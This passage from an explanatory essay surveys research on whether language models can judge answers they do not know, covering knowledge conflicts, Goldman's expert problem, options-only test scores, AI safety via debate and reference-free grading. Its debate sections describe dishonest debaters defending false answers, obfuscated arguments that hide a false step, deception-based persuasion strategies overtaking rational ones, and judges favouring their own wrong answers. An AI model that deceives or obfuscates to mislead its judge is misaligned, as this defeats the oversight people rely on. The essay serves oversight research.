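# Whether language models can judge answers on subjects they do not know

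## Judging an answer without knowing the subject

Language models often have to choose between answers to a question they never learned the answer to. The subject may be obscure or too hard, or the event may have happened after the model's training ended. The model then has to rely on the prompt, which contains only the rival answers, the arguments for them and any sources they claim to have. Researchers disagree about how well a model can choose on that basis. Some expect the true answer to have better arguments behind it, some think a model can judge answers only to questions it could have answered itself, and others would prefer that the model decline to choose.

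In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote prompts about invented people for 13 language models. One prompt contains two records of Sarah Kim, a small business owner of the invented Evendese nationality, and a question about her date of birth. The record attributed to the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives 14 August 1987, while the record attributed to two social media users gives 15 October 1986. The records are otherwise identical, including her height and eye colour. Because the models have no prior knowledge of her, they can use only the dates and the source names to choose an answer.

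Most people would reasonably pick 1987, since registries exist to record births. But Sarah Kim does not exist, so it is unclear what would make that answer correct.

### Truth, agreement and plausibility

The *judge* is the model or person evaluating the answers, and a *candidate answer* is any answer that the prompt gives it to evaluate. A candidate answer can have three merits that people easily confuse. It is true if it matches the world. It agrees with the context if it matches something in the prompt, which may itself be wrong. It sounds right if it has features that true answers usually have, such as a sensible date, the proper technical words, and a confident tone.

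Answers are often plausible or consistent with the context without being true. If a real woman was born in 1987 and the only document in the prompt gives 1986, then "1986" agrees with the context but is false. A judge could reject "1687" without any document, because nobody who runs a shop today was born then. Reading experiments differ in which of these properties they score. A test that rewards a model for repeating the document measures reading. A test with invented people can measure which date a model favours and how the choice shifts with the source, but not whether the model found the truth.

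A language model learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Its *stored knowledge* is what it retains from that text and can recall without help from the prompt. Papers usually call this "parametric knowledge" because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. This date is not a sharp boundary, because people keep writing about an event for years, and a model may have little stored knowledge of the last months before its cutoff.

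The *context* is everything in the prompt, including documents, arguments, claimed sources, and earlier messages. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between two passages in the context, or between the context and the model's stored knowledge. Sarah Kim's two birth dates conflict only with each other. If the records had been about Marie Curie, the model's stored knowledge of her birth date would also have competed with them.

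The *prior* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers before it sees any evidence in the context. For Sarah Kim it should be about even. Schuster and colleagues checked this by removing the sources and counting how often each model preferred the altered value of a record to the original. The rates ranged from 48.7% to 53.6%. An average near one half can hide a bias, and many of these models leaned towards a table because of its position in the prompt, so the experimenters showed every pair in both orders.

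### Four ways to make a judge ignorant

It is hard to find a subject that a model trained on much of the public internet doesn't know, so experimenters have to create the ignorance they want to test. They have four main ways of doing this, and each leaves the model with different information for judging an answer.

Researchers can invent the subject, as with Sarah Kim. The judge then has no information about the person but a good deal about the world she supposedly lives in. Schuster and colleagues asked their models to sort made-up source names into types such as newspaper and government agency, and every model got at least 98% right. So the judge can still use a *source cue*, a sign of who says something or how it is presented, such as a title, an institution or the format of a scientific paper.

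Experimenters can ask about an event after the judge's knowledge cutoff, since they can look up the answer and the judge cannot recall it. But the judge's training data covers the situation before the cutoff (who held the office, which team was strong), so the judge rarely assigns equal probability to the possible answers. It may rate a false claim that continues an old trend above a true but surprising one.

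Researchers can handicap a judge by withholding a text. Usually the models that argue can read a passage that settles the question and the judge cannot, which is called an *information asymmetry*. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In a *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer, which may be true or false, and the judge decides whether to accept it. The judge has the arguments, perhaps some quotations, and its own sense of how stories and articles tend to go. This handicap is much milder than the one that follows, because the judge could often answer the question easily if it had the text.

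The last handicap is a subject beyond the judge's ability. A weak model assessing a proof in advanced mathematics has every line in its prompt but cannot tell whether one line follows from another. The judge usually has partial knowledge, which makes its ignorance hard to measure. That knowledge may let it rule out a bad option, or may draw it towards a common misconception and push its score below chance. An experimenter can guarantee ignorance by asking about an invented person, but has to measure it when the subject is real and hard, most simply by asking the judge the same question without any help.

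### How far the evidence should move the judge

Suppose there are two candidate answers, A and B, and exactly one is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{context})}{P(B \mid \text{context})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{context} \mid A)}{P(\text{context} \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. If the judge has no prior preference, it equals 1, and the odds on A are the probability of this context if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

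Let A be the registry's date and B the rival date, and assume for simplicity that a single social media user gives B. Suppose, for illustration, that the registry is right 80% of the time and the user 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. The registry gives A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. The user gives B with probability 0.4 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true. So the odds in favor of A are (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 × 0.667 = 2.67, which is a probability of 2.67/3.67, or 73%.

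A judge with these two sources should therefore choose A and expect to be wrong more than one time in four. The result is also sensitive to the prior. If the judge had started out thinking B was three times as likely as A, the same evidence would leave A at 47%, and B would be the better choice. This is why an experiment on sources needs something like the near-even split that Schuster and colleagues confirmed.

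If the sources are replaced with an advocate who defends A but would have defended B equally well if asked, the advocate's speech is as probable if A is true as if B is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the judge's prior should not change, however fluent the speech is. An argument is informative only to the extent that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, and only experiments can show whether that holds for language models. When the ratio is 1 and the prior is even, the judge has no basis for choosing. The honest reply is then *abstention*, which means declining to choose or saying that the context does not settle the question.

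The weak point of this arithmetic is its inputs, the 80% and the 60%, which somebody had to supply. A judge that does not know the subject cannot work them out by checking the sources' answers against its own.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with their own, but Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman thinks a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to believe that one expert's grounds are better than the other's. He therefore thinks John Hardwig went too far in concluding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

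He lists five kinds of evidence for such a belief:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the two by people qualified to rate them, which includes degrees and other credentials;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. the experts' past track records.

Arguments are the kind of evidence a language model meets most often, but they help less than they seem to. Most of an expert's premises belong to the field itself, so a novice can judge neither whether they are true nor how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can still judge indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the novice may take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Goldman adds that speed and smoothness are poor signs, because a skilled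 debater or a well-coached witness can have both without knowing more. Telling a real rebuttal from an empty one also requires some grasp of the subject.

Agreement looks easier to use, because it only requires counting. Goldman shows with the likelihood ratio above that counting can mislead. Suppose expert X has endorsed a claim and expert Y now endorses it too. Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by

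$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees, claim true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees, claim false})}$$

If Y is the slavish follower of a guru, X, both probabilities are 1 and so is the ratio. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y agrees equally often when X's claims are true and when they are false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and Y's opinion adds nothing to what the novice already learned from X.

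It matters a lot in Sarah Kim's case whether the sources are independent. If four independent social media users, each right 60% of the time, support the 1986 date, the odds on 1987 fall to 4 × (0.667)⁴ = 0.79, a probability of 44%, and 1986 becomes the more likely date. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds fall only to 2.67, and the registry's date of 1987 is still more likely. A judge that sees only four names in a prompt may be unable to tell whether the users are independent.

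In Goldman's account, credentials also rest on agreement, since a university certifies people who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers basic. An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

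Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of all. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's past answers, because a statement beyond a layperson's reach at one time may be easy to check later. Hardly anybody in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can verify without becoming an expert. But the record must be available when the novice has to decide. A juror does not have it, because jurors did not witness the crime and cannot leave the courtroom to look up how the expert witnesses did in earlier trials. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed".

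A language model with only a prompt is in much the same position as the juror. It cannot make inquiries, and prompts seldom include anyone's track record. It relies mainly on what it has learned about kinds of sources, such as that registries keep birth records and that companies like good news about their own products. It can use this knowledge to roughly estimate the 80% and the 60%. But these estimates depend on the prompt labelling the source correctly, and anyone can type the name of a registry above a table.

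### Why a score above chance does not prove judgement

A natural way to test whether a model can judge answers is to compare its share of correct choices with the share expected from guessing, which is 25% when there are four options. Two lines of research suggest that a model can score far above this without any evidence about the subject.

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that do not exist, such as which two particles take part in the invented "Peterson interaction". The writing model marked one option as correct, and other models then answered the question in a fresh session, with the options in a new order. Across 8,840 questions on 17 subjects, models picked the marked option 54% of the time when the writer had produced the question directly. The figure was 86% when the writer had first composed a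 paragraph about the concept and the answering model did not see that paragraph.

The questions had no factual answers, so the scores measure agreement between models, not accuracy. Some of the agreement arose because the marked option was usually the longest in the questions that came from a paragraph. The researchers also tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions and got 35% and 55%, so people could use some clues too, but the models were plainly using more. Exactly what they used is unknown. Zhou and colleagues suspect the overlap in the models' training data, and they found that most of the older models they tried, including one with 20 billion parameters, did little better than chance. The percentages leave out refusals, which were sometimes common. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the direct questions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures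 may not hold for current ones.

The finding means that testing judges on an invented subject does not guarantee that they start with no preference among the answers, at least when a language model invented the subject, because the answer marked correct can bear traces that other models respond to. The finding also weakens the case for polling several models. Models that agree about particles in an imaginary interaction can agree for reasons unrelated to truth, and to that extent they resemble Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. Their agreement on real subjects may still be some evidence of truth, but weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

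The other line of research uses real multiple-choice exams with the questions removed. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the options and asked for the right one. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer letter, by as much as 33 percentage points. The best result, 58.5%, came on a test of everyday common sense in which people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the answer.

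To test whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers gave them the question with four identical copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models did hardly better than the baseline, which suggests that memorisation did not explain their scores. Their performance when shown one option at a time did not account for their scores on the two science and academic tests either, which suggests that they compared the options with one another. Another part of the explanation was that one model, when asked to guess the missing question, could sometimes reconstruct it. In 43 cases where it had chosen the right option and its guessed question was answerable, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the original.

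Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 newer models on three tests, from school science to graduate subjects, and all still scored well above chance when shown only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on the school science test. Letting the models reason before answering raised the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. The written reasoning gives some idea of their methods, though it is weak evidence of how a model chose its answer. One model preferred "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. Another used ordinary stored knowledge, rejecting an option because spiders do not eat grass. When models tried to infer the missing question on the school test, they got its meaning right in 83% of the cases where they then chose the correct answer, and in 9% of the cases where they did not.

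Such success can be fragile. In one example, the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine, on the grounds that the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer, the model picked the bottle.

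These models had all learned school science and were missing only the question, so the results do not show what a model can do in a field it has never learned. They do show that the options on a test are themselves evidence about the answer, because someone who knew the answer wrote the wrong options to go with the right one. Two experts who disagree about an open problem provide no such clues.

An experiment on judgement therefore needs to measure how well the judge scores without the evidence. If a model gets 56% from the options alone and 60% after reading the arguments, the arguments added only 4 of the 35 points by which it beats random guessing. The experiment also needs an estimate of the best score the evidence allows. With the two sources in the worked example, the best possible judge is right 73% of the time, so a model that scores 70% on such cases has used nearly all the evidence,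 while one that scores 95% must have used other information.

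## The view that a true answer can be recognised from the arguments for it

A judge that could never have found an answer itself may still be able to tell which of two answers withstands criticism better. On this view, a language model that cannot recall a fact can still follow a dispute about it, and the side defending the true answer should have more good arguments available.

The best-known form of this view comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In its version of debate, two AI systems choose their own answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to be honest, and a system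 trained only to win should learn honesty.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge only has to understand the passport objection, not think of it. Alice wants to raise it because it weakens Bob's case.

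A debate like this follows a single line of argument through a dispute that may contain thousands. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. If both play as well as possible, that game is evidence about all the other ways the game could have gone.

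This can work exactly for counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 2²⁰, about a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. If Alice's counts are all true, Bob has no false count to point to.

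Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial work, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. This judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could only check a proposed solution, which limits it to the class NP. The researchers call this an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not algorithms.

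The judge still has to understand the step at which the dispute ends, but Irving and colleagues think this takes less knowledge of the subject than it seems to. In one of their examples, the debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who does not know what a functor or an adjoint is can see that her denial contradicts what she has accepted. The researchers expect readers to be uneasy about this, because a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

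They also point out that debate cannot settle whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, because at some point the debaters have to show the judge something they could not have faked. Sarah Kim's date of birth is like the hidden coin. She does not exist, so no debater could produce a fact about her for the judge to check.

The only experiment Irving and colleagues report used pictures and no words. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels picked at random, and it got 59.4% right. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one true and one false, and revealed three pixels each. With these pixels, the classifier picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. Part of the rise came from making the liar commit to one digit, which left the judge with two options instead of ten. When the liar did not have to commit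 and any wrong guess counted as its win, accuracy was 74.4%, still 15 points higher than with random pixels. The judge had already been trained on digits and lacked only the full image.

### A model of when the truth wins

Whether a lie is hard to defend depends on the question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a simple mathematical model to find out for which questions debate favours the truth. They treat the world as a long list of features and a question as a function of some of them. Each debater proposes an answer, and then the debaters take turns revealing the value of one feature at a time, up to *N* each. The judge starts with the correct prior and updates it correctly after each feature. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The model leaves out lies about features, because the judge can check a feature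 and penalise a debater for a lie that the opponent has pointed out.

One of Kovařík and Carey's examples can be pictured as a building with ten doors, each locked with probability ½, independently of the others. The question is whether all ten are locked, and they are. The judge initially gives this a probability of (½)¹⁰, about 0.1%. If each debater can reveal the state of ten doors, the honest one shows that all ten are locked, the judge's probability rises to 1 and the true answer wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that when each debater can reveal *N* features, such as the states of the doors, the true answer always wins if it depends on at most *N* of them, because either debater can reveal them all alone.

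Suppose each debater can reveal only five features. The honest debater shows five locked doors, and the dishonest one describes the windows. The judge then gives "yes" a probability of (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, so the false answer, "no", wins. Showing nine locked doors would only produce a tie. If one door had been unlocked, the honest debater would have argued for "no" and could have won by showing that door.

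Both debaters told the truth about every feature, and the judge's arithmetic was correct. The judge went wrong by ignoring that the debaters had chosen which features to present. A shrewder judge would have noticed that the dishonest debater knew about all ten doors and would have shown an unlocked one if it existed. Irving and colleagues rely on this kind of inference from silence when they count a failure to reply as a defeat. But the inference is only as good as the judge's reasons for thinking that the silent debater knew the reply and had room to give it.

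Kovařík and Carey found that a dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, so that the honest debater has to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. Other questions make the judge change sides repeatedly. If the question is whether the number of locked doors is odd, every locked door that a debater reveals reverses the answer, and a judge who expects most doors to be unlocked will be confident in each new answer. As a rough test, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of the speakers. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

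Debate is more reliable when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. On a logarithmic scale of odds, such evidence simply adds up. Each debater uses its *N* strongest arguments, and the judge ends at

$$\text{final log-odds} = p_0 + E_N^{+} - E_N^{-}$$

where $p_0$ is the prior log-odds and $E_N^{+}$ and $E_N^{-}$ are the combined strengths of the best *N* arguments for and against. The judge's error is the difference between the evidence that the two sides had left over. A short debate can therefore be accurate if a few arguments carry most of the weight, or if the unused ones roughly cancel out.

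### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Irving and colleagues suggested testing debate by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for using debaters more intelligent than the judge. Most of the later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The judge sees the texts only through what the debaters write and quote.

In the first two studies, published in 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, people debated QuALITY questions for one or two turns. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Their own study used a freer format, in which human debaters wrote as they liked and quoted from the text, and judges could ask questions and make requests. Michael and colleagues also dropped the original proposal's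 rule that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught lying. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with consultancy. The researchers credited the length, flexibility and interactivity of their debates for the difference from the earlier studies, but they found no such benefit when language models did the debating.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They selected hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each. Two copies of a model then read the story and each defended one answer for three rounds, in arguments of at most 150 words. They wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's argument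 until the next round.

The debaters could mark passages as quotations from the story. A program compared each passage with the text and labelled it "verified" if it matched exactly. The judge received the question, the two answers, the labelled transcript and instructions to trust only verified quotations. To see what the debate contributed, Khan and colleagues also tested judges with no transcript and judges with a single consultant, who could quote from the story in the same way and defended the wrong answer half the time. To estimate an upper limit, they gave a model judge the full story and took a figure for people from an earlier study.

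| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% |

The model judge's 48% is about what it would have got by guessing, so it evidently did not remember the stories and could not pick out the right answer by its style, as models can on many multiple-choice tests. The 28 points it gained therefore came from the debate. It was as capable as the debaters but did not have the text. People also gained 28 points, although their 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions. They had a better sense of when they were right than the model judges, which were consistently overconfident. When Khan and colleagues dropped every human verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the verdicts on them were 94% accurate.

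Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a model that had not seen the story or been told the right answer picked the version most likely to convince the judge. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate, because the debaters improved more when defending the right answer. With consultants, the judge became less accurate, and persuasion mostly helped the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending true answers, so they had more room to improve at defending false ones.

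Instead of picking the best of 16 arguments, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debater itself. They had a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate against itself and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer was true. They never told it which answers were correct. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts to make its stated confidence more realistic. Over the training, the debater's win rate rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose slightly, by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to be convincing gave no such improvement.

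In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the models' instructions without changing the models. They started with 35 written debating strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, models used the strategies to debate questions about QuALITY stories, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family, and a model wrote variations on the rest. They selected strategies for winning in one version of the experiment, and pairs of strategies for leading the judge to the right answer in another. The strategies selected for winning did at least as well as the others on new questions, and the gap between their results on old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller.

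In one run, a strategy's rating also correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy on new questions (r = 0.89). But that run used only ten questions and included a family of strategies that the researchers had bred to argue badly, which probably strengthened the correlation. In another run, strategies based on deception overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. Under much stronger selection, winning strategies may therefore no longer lead the judge to the truth. Arnesen and colleagues similarly consider the relation between skill and accuracy in the earlier work ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

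### What the quotations contribute

These debates give the judge both arguments and quotations from the story, which it otherwise cannot see. Khan and colleagues tested the two separately by running some debates with only arguments and others with only quotations. The model judge was least accurate with only arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with only quotations, and adding arguments to them lowered its accuracy.

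Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations to decide. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of them, while an invalid leap of logic by the judge contributed to only 2%. In 26%, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all, and the judge would have needed good arguments most in those debates.

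Still, quotations cannot explain the whole result, because the consultants could use them too and their judges did much worse. A consultant with the wrong answer can quote the passages that seem to support it and leave out the others. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know what to ask for, because the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also attributes debate's advantage in these experiments to the evidence it brings out of the passage.

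That leaves the question of how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute. Arnesen and colleagues compared four arrangements to find out:

- with a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time;
- with two consultants on opposite sides, whom the judge assessed separately before the researchers averaged its ratings, it was right 72% of the time;
- with both consultants' speeches in the same prompt, it was right 75% of the time;
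- with a debate, in which each side could answer the other, it was right 77% of the time.

When the two sides never see each other's speeches, 7 points of the 9-point gap between a single consultant and a debate remain. Debates of one round, which leave no room for a reply, were as accurate as debates of two rounds. Refutation is central to the case that Irving and colleagues made, but it had little visible effect here. Arnesen and colleagues point out that their debaters may have been bad at refuting each other, which is plausible for such a small model. The debaters did learn to quote more, and their speeches contained 96% more quoted words by the end of training.

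The comparison also suggests that consultancy was unusually easy to beat in the earlier experiment. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the model judge that Khan and colleagues used agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees is right half the time, because the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the cases. Debate's advantage over a single consultant was 22 points with Khan's model judge and 9 points with a judge trained to be less agreeable. The debaters differed too, so the judge may not account for the whole change.

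I would therefore be wrong to credit the judge's reasoning with the full 28 points.

Most of the evidence suggests that sentences from the story itself help the judge most, and that competition between the debaters ensures the judge sees the right ones.

An ordinary prompt lacks these labels, because no program has compared its quotations with their sources. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verifiable evidence. Without it, they write, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not find out. Even with the labels, their model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations after being told not to. Results are less consistent when there is no hidden text to quote from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found gains for human judges but mixed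 results for weaker models.

### Arguments too long to check

One good quotation can settle a dispute about a short story. A harder question may take hundreds of steps to argue, which lets a dishonest debater make an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Beth Barnes called these "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after experiments in which people debated counterintuitive physics questions.

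Suppose an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If it challenges a step at random, 199 times out of 200 the judge will find that step sound and side with the liar. So the lie is easier to tell than to refute, even if the two debaters are equally capable. The debate about prime numbers avoids this problem only because Bob can count the primes himself and so always knows which half is false.

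Irving and colleagues had already worried about debates too long for a judge to follow. Part of their answer is to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. In a board game, for example, a debater could claim that the game will not finish within 100 moves, and prove it by keeping the game going that long. This would replace some false verdicts with admissions of uncertainty. Winning this way has to be hard, though, because debate is useless if a debater can win by claiming ignorance about everything.

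Another reply is to reduce the computation the honest debater needs. The original proof assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, for example, 50² is 2,500 steps, while 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion. Their protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original proof did not cover.

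In 2025, the same three researchers proposed another protocol, prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes the protocol's aim as reducing the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate.

The 2023 result limits how much work an honest debater has to do. It does not show that a particular language model can check the step at which a dispute ends, which is the harder requirement for a judge that does not know the subject. The story debates hardly test the objection either, since Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words. Michael and colleagues left it to future work on harder questions to test whether obfuscated arguments become an obstacle in practice. Weak judges may have trouble much sooner than the 200-step example suggests, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in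 judging the story debates fell significantly after the second round.

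## The view that a model can grade only what it could answer

The judges in the story debates could check answers against sentences from the story. Without such sentences or some other way to check an answer, a judge can only compare it with what it already finds plausible. On this view, a model grades wrongly where it would answer wrongly, because the same false belief causes both mistakes.

"Could answer" has to include what the model could work out from the prompt. A judge that has read the decisive quotation from a story could answer the question itself, so the story debates don't refute the view. The view is only that good arguments can't replace the missing fact when neither the model's stored knowledge nor the context contains anything that settles the question.

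A very simple grader shows what this would mean. Suppose the judge has to choose between a true and a false candidate answer. It works out its own answer, which is right with probability $a$, and picks the candidate that matches. When its own answer is wrong, it matches the false candidate with probability $m$, and the judge picks that one. Otherwise neither candidate matches and the judge guesses. Its share of correct choices is

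$$a + (1-a)\,\frac{1-m}{2}$$

If the judge can answer 60% of the questions and a quarter of its errors match the false candidate, it chooses correctly 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 75% of the time. It is right every time on the questions it can answer but only 37.5% of the time on the rest, which is worse than random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found that models agree with each other even about concepts that do not exist, so a false answer from one model may well be the one another model would have given.

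Real judges can notice a contradiction or a calculation error without knowing the answer. The experiments below give some idea of how much that helps.

### Grading finance questions with and without a correct answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this view. Financial professionals wrote 160 hard questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts under the accounting standard IFRS 16. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older test, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, failing any that was wrong in any part. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

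Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task they marked a single answer, and in the other they chose between an answer the human markers had accepted and one the markers had rejected. For reference, the judge saw its own answer to the question, one written by a person, or none. Since each judge had also answered the questions itself, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong.

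They measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. With two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.78 means agreement on 89% of cases, and 0.30 means 65%. These are the results for choosing between two answers:

| Judge | Its own attempt | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
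|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
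| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the human markers on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Using the judge's own answer as the reference improved agreement when that answer was right and usually reduced it when the answer was wrong, as it would for the simple grader above.

On the questions GPT-4o had failed, a human-written reference raised its agreement from 0.30 to 0.83, as the last column shows. This suggests that those questions aren't just harder for anyone to grade, and that GPT-4o could follow the candidate answers well enough once it had a correct one to compare them with. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could grade better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

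The reference has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers edited the human-written references to contain a mistake. Mistakes in references are common in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

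The judges retained some ability on questions they had failed, since 0.30 and 0.39 are well above zero. This may be partly because the pairs often set a good answer from one model against a visibly bad one from another. When the judges marked a single answer without a reference, kappa on the questions they had failed was only 0.03 to 0.18. Some of the failure comes from self-preference. The judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and a judge has, by definition, written a wrong answer to any question it failed.

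All five judges knew a good deal about accounting and failed on particular questions. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and the other four answered between 36% and 52%. Each judge had only one attempt at a question, so the split between questions it could and could not answer is rough. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones would presumably fail fewer of the questions.

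### Predicting which answers are wrong

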